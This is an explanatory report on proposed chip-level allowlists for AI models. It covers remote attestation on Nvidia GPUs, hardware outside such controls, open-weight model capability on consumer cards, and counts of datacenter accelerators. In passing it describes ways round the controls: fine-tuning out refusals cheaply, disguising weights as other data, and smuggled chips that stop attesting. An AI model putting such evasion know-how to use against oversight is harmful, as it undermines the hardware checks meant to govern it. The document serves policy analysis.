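# AI hardware outside model allowlists: datacenter chips, consumer GPUs, neural processors and how long the gaps would last

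## What does an allowlist on AI chips cover, and what counts as a gap?

An allowlist on AI chips is a proposed rule, enforced by the chip itself, that the chip would run only AI models approved by some authority. The idea comes from compute governance, the part of AI policy that works through hardware because hardware is easier to count and track than software. An allowlist covers only chips that a manufacturer has built or altered to enforce it. The coverage gap consists of the many millions of other chips that can run AI models.

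A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights; inference means running the finished model to produce text, code or images. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which developers usually do on accelerators, chips built to do many such calculations at once. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor users and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone can download the weights, adapt them and run them without the developer's involvement.

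### Why control would move to the chip

Weights cannot be recalled once they are public, and Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks it unlikely that any single jurisdiction could contain the copies. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and its users were increasingly publishing adapted versions of existing ones. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training, called fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. One experiment that Gomes cites did this with ten examples for less than $0.20. It worked on both an open model and a closed model with a fine-tuning service, so a ban on publishing weights would only partly fix this weakness. Gomes concludes that controls should be placed in the hardware that runs the copies.

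The simplest proposal for an allowlist on AI chips is a 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* A GPU would load a model only if it came with a safety certificate, much as a web browser checks a site's encryption certificate. The check would sit in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. The post concedes that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and suggests certifying integrity instead, so that the chip would run a developer's original release and block altered copies. That would also stop researchers and hobbyists from running harmless variants, so the post would apply the rule only to dangerously powerful models. But the chip would then have to distinguish powerful models from weak ones, and an uncertified file has no reliable label showing which kind it contains.

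Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a stricter design. An international authority would certify operations as specific as inference with Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on one type of Nvidia server. It would issue the GPU code for that job, and chips would run no other code. The code has to be listed as well as the model because a GPU only does arithmetic. If it accepted any program, a user could pass off a forbidden model's weights as data for a physics simulation. Scher and Thiergart think a list of forbidden operations would be much harder to develop. Blocking backpropagation, the step in training that works out how to adjust the weights, might take 2 to 15 years to develop and might prove impossible, because it is mathematically similar to permitted work. They estimate 2 to 5 years for the list of approved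 code. The drawback of that list is that everything else the chip does needs approval too.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, an add-on that seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which checks or restricts what the chip does. Authorities could sign a particular model, with particular safeguards, as safe, and the chip would keep running it even after the owner's general operating licence had lapsed. They could sign common scientific simulations in the same way. Most chips used for inference might then need no licence, and only developers who wanted a general-purpose machine would apply for one. Petrie and colleagues say the main risk is that a model's potential for misuse may come to light long after its release, when nobody could withdraw an irrevocable approval. A companion report, *International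 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), mentions a narrower use, in which chips that might fall into the wrong hands would run only certain models with their protections switched on.

Several related proposals restrict chips without restricting which models they run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows or stops until its operator obtains another key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that firmware could add such a scheme to existing chips like Nvidia's H100 within about a year. A licensed chip would still run any model its owner chose. Gomes emphasises hardware but also does not propose an allowlist. That paper's three starting rules would require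 signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to attested machines, and have the hardware check in regularly to confirm compliance.

### How a chip attests

A regulator also needs to check from a distance whether a chip applies the rule. The usual method is remote attestation, in which the chip issues a signed report of its identity and the firmware or software loaded on it, and someone elsewhere checks the report. Cloud customers already use this method to check that nobody has tampered with the servers they rent. Intel (2026) documents this process for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs.

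The check starts when the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that is used only once. Software on the server passes the nonce to the GPU's driver and asks for evidence. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and a set of measurements, which are hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware, and signs the report with a secret key. The signature is useful evidence because Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 at the factory, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains.

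The verifier, here a service that Nvidia runs, then checks that the signature leads back to Nvidia through a chain of certificates, none of which Nvidia has revoked. It also checks that the nonce matches, which rules out an old report saved when the machine would still have passed. Finally, it compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for genuine firmware and drivers, called "golden measurements". If every check passes, the customer receives a signed token and can decide, for instance, whether to send the server confidential data. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

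Intel's sample token for a set of Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, lists the hardware model, a unique device number, the driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot is on and debugging is off. It doesn't list the AI model in the chip's memory. Intel also considers the GPU's report incomplete without a second report from the server's CPU, which covers the protected virtual machine that sends the GPU its work.

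A weight allowlist would therefore also need a trusted program, in the GPU's firmware or in that virtual machine, to hash the weights as they load, look for the hash on a signed list and stop the load if the hash is missing. The attestation report would have to cover this program too, or an owner could remove it. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so every fine-tuned variant would need its own entry, as would every quantized copy, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory.

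### Four levels of coverage

Chips differ in how much of this machinery they have and in whether anyone uses it.

| Level | What the chip does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Cannot issue a signed report for a distant party to check | Accelerators older than the feature |
| Able to attest | Has the keys and firmware, but reports to nobody | An H100 whose owner never set attestation up |
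| Attesting | Issues reports that someone checks | An H100 in a confidential cloud service |
| Enforcing | Blocks every model that is not on the approved list | None on sale |

If a chip is able to attest, its owner can make it do so with software such as Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's optional monitoring service for datacenters. Making a chip enforce restrictions is a much larger step. An attesting chip still runs whatever its owner loads. Aarne and Petrie point out that verification works only through the threat of punishment, such as a halt to further chip sales, and a smuggler who has already hidden the chips can stop answering requests. An enforcing chip would keep its restrictions wherever it was taken. The objection to enforcement is as much political as technical, because whoever sets the rules easily gains a great deal of power over every user.

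No chip on sale appears to be at the enforcing level. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, and none is a chip that checks weights against a list. It rates the closest mechanisms, off-switches built into the chip and remote disablement, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) reports the same view of enforcement in general, that it consists mostly of policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described flexHEGs as conceptual and their timeline as uncertain.

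A few existing products and prototypes come close to an allowlist on AI chips. Taalas, a chip company, makes inference chips with one model's weights built permanently into the silicon, which generate about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Such a chip cannot run another model in place of its own, but Taalas chooses the model for commercial reasons and no authority keeps a list. A commenter on the forum proposal cites Apple's chips as a precedent because they block software that Apple has not signed. But that check applies to programs, and an approved app can load weights that Apple has never seen. The proposer has built a proof of concept for the certificate check, but it uses a security feature of AMD's server CPUs because Nvidia's CUDA is closed to outsiders.

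At the end of 2026, the coverage gap includes every chip in use that can run an AI model. The lower levels still matter because they affect how the gap might shrink. A chip that can attest already has protected keys and secure boot, which a manufacturer might use to build a restriction. Older chips would need to be replaced or given extra hardware, such as a flexHEG retrofit.

Some hardware might be exempt from an allowlist by design. Aarne and Petrie think a flexHEG regime could probably exempt consumer GPUs, the cards sold for gaming, provided that nobody could stockpile them in large clusters. They reason partly that a criminal with a few gaming cards would be unlikely to get hold of a powerful model's weights, since flexHEGs would protect those too. That may hold for closed models, but it fails for open-weight models, which are the reason for wanting an allowlist in the first place. Exempt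 hardware that can run open-weight models therefore counts as a gap, whether or not a regulator would find it worth pursuing. Petrie and colleagues doubt that pursuing it would be worthwhile, because people intent on misuse can practically always find a small amount of unrestricted computing power.

### Chips, computing power and memory

Counting chips can mislead because their computing power varies so much. A common unit for comparing them is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of one Nvidia H100. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

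Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy, based on paper specifications. For an allowlist, its biggest omission is memory. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chip or group of chips that runs it, and the speed of that memory also matters. Scher and Thiergart divide inference into two stages. The chip first processes the user's prompt, which depends mainly on arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory. H100e is therefore a partial guide to how a chip performs in the first stage and a poor guide to how it performs in the second.

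Measuring chips by their 8-bit arithmetic also leaves out their 4-bit performance. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are substantially more powerful than the H100's generation in 4-bit arithmetic, which suits heavily quantized models. These differences add up, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with tools) had grown 4.6 times in the past year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. A gap measured in H100e could therefore look steadier than the amount of AI work it can support.

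The size of a gap depends on whether it is measured in chips, computing power or memory, as Amazon's Trainium2 shows. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that a Trainium2 has about 66% of an H100's operations per second and a similar amount of memory, and estimates that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million of them by the end of 2025. If an allowlist covered every accelerator except these, the gap at the central estimate would be 2.5 million chips, with the computing power of only about 1.65 million H100s (1.65 million H100e) but roughly the memory of 2.5 million. The H100e figure would therefore be a misleading guide to how many copies of an open-weight model the chips could run at once.

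Huawei's Ascend 910B is weaker still. You et al. convert about 400,000 of them, made in 2024, into 140,000 H100e. The Trainium2 gap is about six times as large as that batch by number of chips and nearly twelve times as large by computing power. The number of chips better indicates how many devices a regulator would have to find, alter or replace. Computing power matters most for training and for serving many users at once. Memory determines which models the hardware can hold, so a large stock of gaming cards or phones may contain few devices with room for a capable model.

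## What hardware is enough to run a capable open-weight model?

Two short formulas show whether an open-weight model fits in a machine's memory and how fast the machine can run it. One good gaming card can run a model about as capable as the world's best models were six to twelve months earlier. The strongest open-weight models need datacenter servers or dozens of linked gaming cards.

### How much memory a model needs

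The first formula gives the size of the weights:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's weights are numbers called parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 32 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes of memory, which is 16 GB. It fits on a single RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which has 32 GB. A one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 500 GB, or sixteen of those cards.

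The machine also needs memory for the context, meaning the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The chip keeps intermediate results for every token of context in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them for each new token. When Epoch AI worked out in August 2025 which models fit on gaming cards, it allowed about 7 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. It counted 0.54 bytes per parameter rather than 0.5, as is typical of 4-bit formats. On these assumptions, a 24 GB card such as the older RTX 4090 can hold a model of at most about 27 billion parameters, and the RTX 5090 can hold one of about 40 billion.

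Longer contexts lower these limits. Some models reason at length before they answer and produce 20,000 tokens, which Epoch AI estimates require a cache of about 16 GB. The same calculation then leaves room for about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 11 billion on the RTX 4090. These figures are conservative because software can shrink the cache.

A model slightly too big for a card's memory will still run, but slowly. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), an experiment on reasoning in language models, used a gaming card with 12 GB of memory, which could hold models of up to 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model took up about 21 GB, so the software left part of it in the computer's main memory for the CPU to process. This didn't change the answers, but long ones took disproportionately long.

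### What quantization costs

Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB of memory. Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a smaller set of values, so that it takes only 8 or 4 bits to store. Halving the bits halves both the memory needed and the data that the chip has to read for each token, so the model also runs faster.

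The rounding makes the model slightly worse. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested eight open-weight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on three sets of 10,000 reasoning questions. Each halving of the bits lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 54.5% on a test of graduate-level questions at 16 bits, 52% at 8 and 49% at 4.

For a fixed amount of memory, a large model at 4 bits is usually a better choice than a small one at 16 bits. Qwen3-14B at 4 bits takes up 7 GB and scored half a point higher on exam-style questions than Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which takes up 8 GB. The quality loss from rounding may be greater on long tasks where small errors accumulate. Rounding to fewer than 4 bits tends to reduce quality much more.

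### How fast the model runs

To generate a token, the chip has to read every weight that the calculation uses. For a single user this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 can read about 1,792 GB per second from memory. If a model needs to read 16 GB of weights for each token, the card can generate at most 112 tokens per second. Apple's M4 Max, a top laptop chip, reads 546 GB per second and could generate at most 34. An iPhone 16 Pro has only 8 GB of memory, too little to hold that model. It could hold an 8-billion-parameter model and, at roughly 60 GB per second, generate up to 15 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

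Many recent models avoid part of this limit with a design called mixture-of-experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into smaller parts, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The memory still has to hold all the experts, because the next token may need different ones, but the chip reads only the chosen few. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory the model needs, and active parameters, those used for a given token, determine how fast it can run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active per token.

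The table gives the ceiling for each device in tokens per second, with all weights at 4 bits.

| Model | Weights | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | M4 Max (128 GB) | iPhone 16 Pro (8 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, dense | 4 GB | 448 | 137 | 15 |
| 32 billion, dense | 16 GB | 112 | 34 | Does not fit |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 15 GB | 1,195 | 364 | Does not fit |
| 120 billion, 5 billion active | 60 GB | Does not fit | 218 | Does not fit |
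| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Real speeds are lower, especially for mixture-of-experts models, because the chip does other work between reads. It also has to read the KV cache. With Epoch AI's 7 GB cache, the RTX 5090's ceiling for the 32-billion-parameter model falls from 112 tokens per second to about 78.

Mixture-of-experts models also make less specialised hardware useful. An ordinary desktop PC reads its main memory at perhaps 80 GB per second, which would limit a dense 32-billion-parameter model to 5 tokens per second. The 30-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active could reach about 50 tokens per second without a graphics card, although a long prompt would take a while to process. But Epoch AI notes that a mixture-of-experts model performs worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, though better than one with the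 same number of active parameters.

The speed formula applies to one user at a time. A server with many users can read the weights once to produce a token for every user in the batch. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured this on a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell datacenter chips, with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their power and energy figures imply that the chip answered about 40 times as many queries per second when it handled 64 at once. Bandwidth therefore roughly indicates what one person can do with one card, but it greatly understates what a datacenter chip can do for many users.

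### How far gaming-card models trail the frontier

In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate was for an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500.

The study set a size limit of 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. For each of four measures, it fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models under the limit and another to those of the frontier models, then calculated the average time between the two lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and a little over 7 months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

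The longer lag on LM Arena might mean that the other measures overstate how capable small models are. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. But the study left out models that need to be held partly in main memory. Including them would have shortened the lag modestly, though they run more slowly.

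*Epoch AI's Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, had no newer estimate for gaming cards in late November 2026, but the group's other data allow a rough update. In May 2026 Epoch AI scored Qwen 3.5 Flash at 144.9 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Qwen 3.5 Flash is Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026 that is small enough for an RTX 5090. In Epoch AI's record of frontier scores, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 in March 2025, so the lag is about 11 months, near the top of the earlier range. The margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer.

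### How far the best open-weight models trail

Without the size limit, open-weight models come closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

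The lag is shortest on the day a model comes out and then grows until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights in November. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Epoch AI's May 2026 study found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The study counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better, which favors open models. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would raise the lag to six months. Epoch AI also measured a gap of 8 points on its index. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late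 2024, so that gap equals nearly seven months of progress, which supports the six-month figure.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests.

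For an allowlist, the gap in cybersecurity matters more than the average gap, because hacking is one of the main misuses an allowlist would aim to prevent. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

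Even a model this far behind can do harm. In another of Epoch AI's October tests, GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Some developers try to limit this risk. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, though further training by users might restore some of it.

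These leading models are far too large for a gaming card. Maier reports that Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the weights alone need 1,400 GB, which would fill 44 RTX 5090s or 18 H100s with 80 GB each. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token. Its weights need 550 GB at 4 bits, and a few desktop computers have almost enough memory, at 512 GB. Anyone else needs a server or a cluster, so if an allowlist covered datacenter chips, most people outside it would be limited to models that fit on gaming cards, which have the longer lag.

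### Why the same card runs better models each year

A graphics card bought in 2022 can run a much better model in 2026, even though its memory and bandwidth haven't changed. Developers have learned to get more out of each parameter, partly by training small models on far more text. Training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Developers also train small models on answers written by larger ones, and use reinforcement learning to teach the small models to reason step by step.

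*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measured this progress as "capability density", the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the number that model actually has. The highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months, so a model half the size could match the best performance of about three months earlier. The rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model. If it held for a year, the same card could run the equivalent of a model about 12 times larger than it could at the start.

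Scores for models of similar size show the same trend. On GPQA-Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Mistral 7B scored 18% in October 2023, below the 25% expected from guessing. In May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61%, about the same as Anthropic's best model of October 2024. Each model needs about 4 GB for its weights at 4 bits, so almost any gaming card that can run the first can also run the second.

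Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a similar rise on a set of chat and reasoning queries. The best local model successfully handled 23% of them in 2023 and 71% in 2025. But the hardware changed too, from a 24 GB workstation card to a 128 GB Apple machine, and the 2025 model was too large for the older card. A fairer comparison uses Qwen3-32B, which would fit on that card if quantized to 4 bits. It handled 69.5% of the queries, or roughly 65% after subtracting about 5 points for quantization. Someone who kept the 2023 card could therefore have had about 42 of the 48 points of improvement.

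*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that drop comes from better algorithms, which also benefit existing hardware. Better hardware and economic forces such as competition also lower prices, but they don't help someone running a model on an old card.

Small models have improved more slowly at remembering facts than at reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend as reasoning, accuracy at a fixed model size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was under 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Newer models that fit on an old card therefore reason better but are not noticeably better at recalling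 facts, although the card's owner can make up for some of this by giving the model documents or a search tool.

Better reasoning also takes more time. Epoch AI found that the average length of reasoning models' output was growing fivefold a year. At the maximum speeds in the table, a 32-billion-parameter model takes at least 3 minutes to write a 20,000-token answer on an RTX 5090 and at least 10 minutes on an M4 Max. The 8-billion-parameter model on the phone would need over 20 minutes. Old hardware can therefore become more capable while finishing fewer answers per hour.

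Hardware outside an allowlist can become more capable without new sales, as long as developers keep publishing better weights. Counts of chips or H100e would not reflect this. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), an advocate of local AI, forecast that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity, so the card would then be about two years behind. That lag is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months for general ability, but it would still put the hacking skills of early-2026 frontier models on a gaming PC by around the start of 2028.

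### What one machine can fine-tune

Fine-tuning needs more memory than inference. The standard method, which adjusts every weight, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine must also store the size of each adjustment and running averages of past ones. At that rate, an RTX 5090 could fully fine-tune a model of at most 2 billion parameters, and a server with eight H100s could fine-tune one of somewhat less than 40 billion.

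Most people who fine-tune a model on a single card use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. Since the frozen weights can stay at 4 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 17 GB, leaving about 15 GB on an RTX 5090 for training. That should be enough if the training examples are fairly short. A 12 GB card can do the same with an 8-billion-parameter model. A card can generally fine-tune most of the models it can comfortably run.

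The computation is also manageable. Training with this method takes roughly four to six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of data. A card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second could train a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, about the length of dozens of books, in about four or five hours. Removing a model's refusals can take far less computation, since the experiment Gomes cites needed only ten examples.

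Training a capable model from scratch would take too long on one machine. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 trillion trillion operations to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. The same card would need about 1,500 years to perform that many operations.

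## How many datacenter accelerators are installed, and how many support attestation?

At the end of 2025, companies worldwide owned about 21 million datacenter AI chips, with computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s (H100e). By early December 2026, that computing power had probably grown to around 50 million H100e. None of the chips owned at the end of 2025 blocks unapproved models. Nearly half of them were Nvidia GPUs that can attest, but few of them do. Nvidia's monitoring service covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, and some of those may not send signed reports.

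### How Epoch AI counts chips

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI, which has to estimate sales because chip companies seldom publish them. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, for example, this revenue was $102.3 billion. If about 80% of it came from the H100 and its successor the H200, at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation gives 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

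Epoch AI uses different methods for the other makers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's AI revenue and an estimate of what each TPU costs. It estimates AMD's sales from revenue, Amazon's mainly from a figure Amazon disclosed, and Huawei's from analysts' reports.

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for many of its estimates, and most run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. Applied to 20 million H100e, that margin would give a range of 13 million to 30 million. The true margin is probably narrower, because errors in separate estimates partly cancel out and because Nvidia has disclosed some totals. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch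 AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Using Huang's numbers would raise the world total by less than 1 million H100e.

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Amazon figures, with good reason. You et al. put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, but Epoch AI cut that estimate to about 1.4 million in March 2026, after switching from inferences about Amazon's datacenters to Amazon's own disclosure.

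Epoch AI's count omits the L40, a cheaper datacenter card from Nvidia's Ada Lovelace generation, because there is little information about its sales. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, which would be 200,000 to 300,000 cards at an assumed price of $10,000. The count also excludes Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers few compared with Google's and Amazon's. But it includes retired chips and chips that have arrived but are not yet running.

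### Why the published totals differ

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e. Two Epoch AI statements from April imply a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google's 5 million H100e were roughly 25% of the total, and that explorer's *Changelog* records the removal of about 1 million H100e counted by mistake, or around 5% of the total.

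Most of the difference comes from rounding and dates. "More than 15 million" was a minimum, and the entries in a late-January version of Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 18 million H100e. That table ends in October 2025 for Nvidia and Google and in September for AMD. Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows sales of about 4.5 million H100e for the whole fourth quarter, of which about 3.1 million are missing from the table.

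Epoch AI also revised its models twice, and the effects nearly cancel out. Its *Changelog* for the sales data shows that in January it began assuming Google had moved to new TPU generations more quickly. This raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, or about 0.8 million H100e, but their number by only 5%. The March cut to Trainium2 removed about 0.7 million H100e. The late-January table already includes the TPU change, so subtracting only the Trainium2 cut from its 18 million and adding the missing 3.1 million gives a little over 20 million, which agrees with the April statements.

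Growth rates in Epoch AI's later publications allow a rough estimate of the total for December 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate after the fourth quarter of 2025, chipmakers would have delivered about 30 million more H100e by early December 2026, for a total of about 50 million. This extrapolation is much less certain than the count for 2025.

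### Makers and generations

The table breaks down the stock at the end of 2025. It combines Epoch AI's late-January table, the Trainium2 cut and Voronoi's fourth-quarter sales figures. The number of chips sold in the last months of the year is inferred from their computing power, assuming nearly all of Nvidia's were Blackwells.

| Maker and generation | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|
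| Nvidia Ampere (A100, A800) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| Google TPU | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | about 21 | about 20 |

The two totals are close only by coincidence. Nvidia made about half of the chips but supplied two-thirds of the computing power, because each Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e. There are nearly as many Google TPUs as Nvidia Hoppers and Amperes combined, but many of the TPUs are less powerful. The 2.4 million v5e TPUs, a low-cost model, have less computing power than half a million H100s.

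Ampere GPUs supply less than 2% of the computing power, but they matter more for an allowlist than that share implies. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB, enough to hold the 550 GB of weights in Amazon's Ergo at 4 bits. Three such servers could hold Kimi K3, which needs 1,400 GB. Ampere, the oldest generation in the table, can therefore run models far too large for a gaming card, though more slowly than newer servers can. Some of the million Amperes may be out of use by now, since Epoch AI estimates that a datacenter GPU typically lasts three to six years.

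### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, with the equivalent of nearly 4 million Nvidia H100s in TPUs and about 1 million in other chips. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. That leaves roughly a quarter for everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI, governments and universities.

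Ownership of Nvidia's GPUs is less concentrated than ownership of accelerators overall, because Google and Amazon keep nearly all of their own chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data estimates that the five companies accounted for a little over 55% of Nvidia's datacenter revenue in 2025. Microsoft was the largest buyer at about 21%, followed by Meta at about 13%. Ownership of Google's chips may also become less concentrated, as Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026.

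This concentration would make attestation easier to introduce. A government that persuaded five companies to send it signed reports would cover most of the world's computing power, provided their chips can produce such reports. But the companies that own the chips often rent them to others. OpenAI, for instance, rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. A regulator could deal with the owners about the hardware, but would still need a way to learn which models their tenants run.

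The rest would be harder to reach because no one has a full list of the owners. Epoch AI groups them under "Other", without a comprehensive breakdown.

### Which chips can attest

Nvidia offers two kinds of attestation, which cover different GPU generations. The older kind is part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company that owns the server. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support this mode, but the server's owner has to turn it on.

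The newer kind of attestation comes with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for datacenters, and works on machines not in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia's setup guide, *RPM Installation*, limits this attestation to Blackwell and later GPUs. Fleet Intelligence can monitor a Hopper's temperature or workload but doesn't request a signed report from it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 extended monitoring to Ampere and Ada Lovelace cards, which the service had previously rejected.

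| Chips | Attestation in confidential-computing mode | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | No | Monitoring only |
| Nvidia Ada Lovelace | No | Monitoring only |
| Nvidia Hopper | Yes | Monitoring only |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes | Monitoring and attestation |
| Nvidia Rubin | Likely | Monitoring and attestation |
| Google TPU | Unclear | Not covered |
| Amazon Trainium | Unclear | Not covered |
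| AMD Instinct | Unclear | Not covered |

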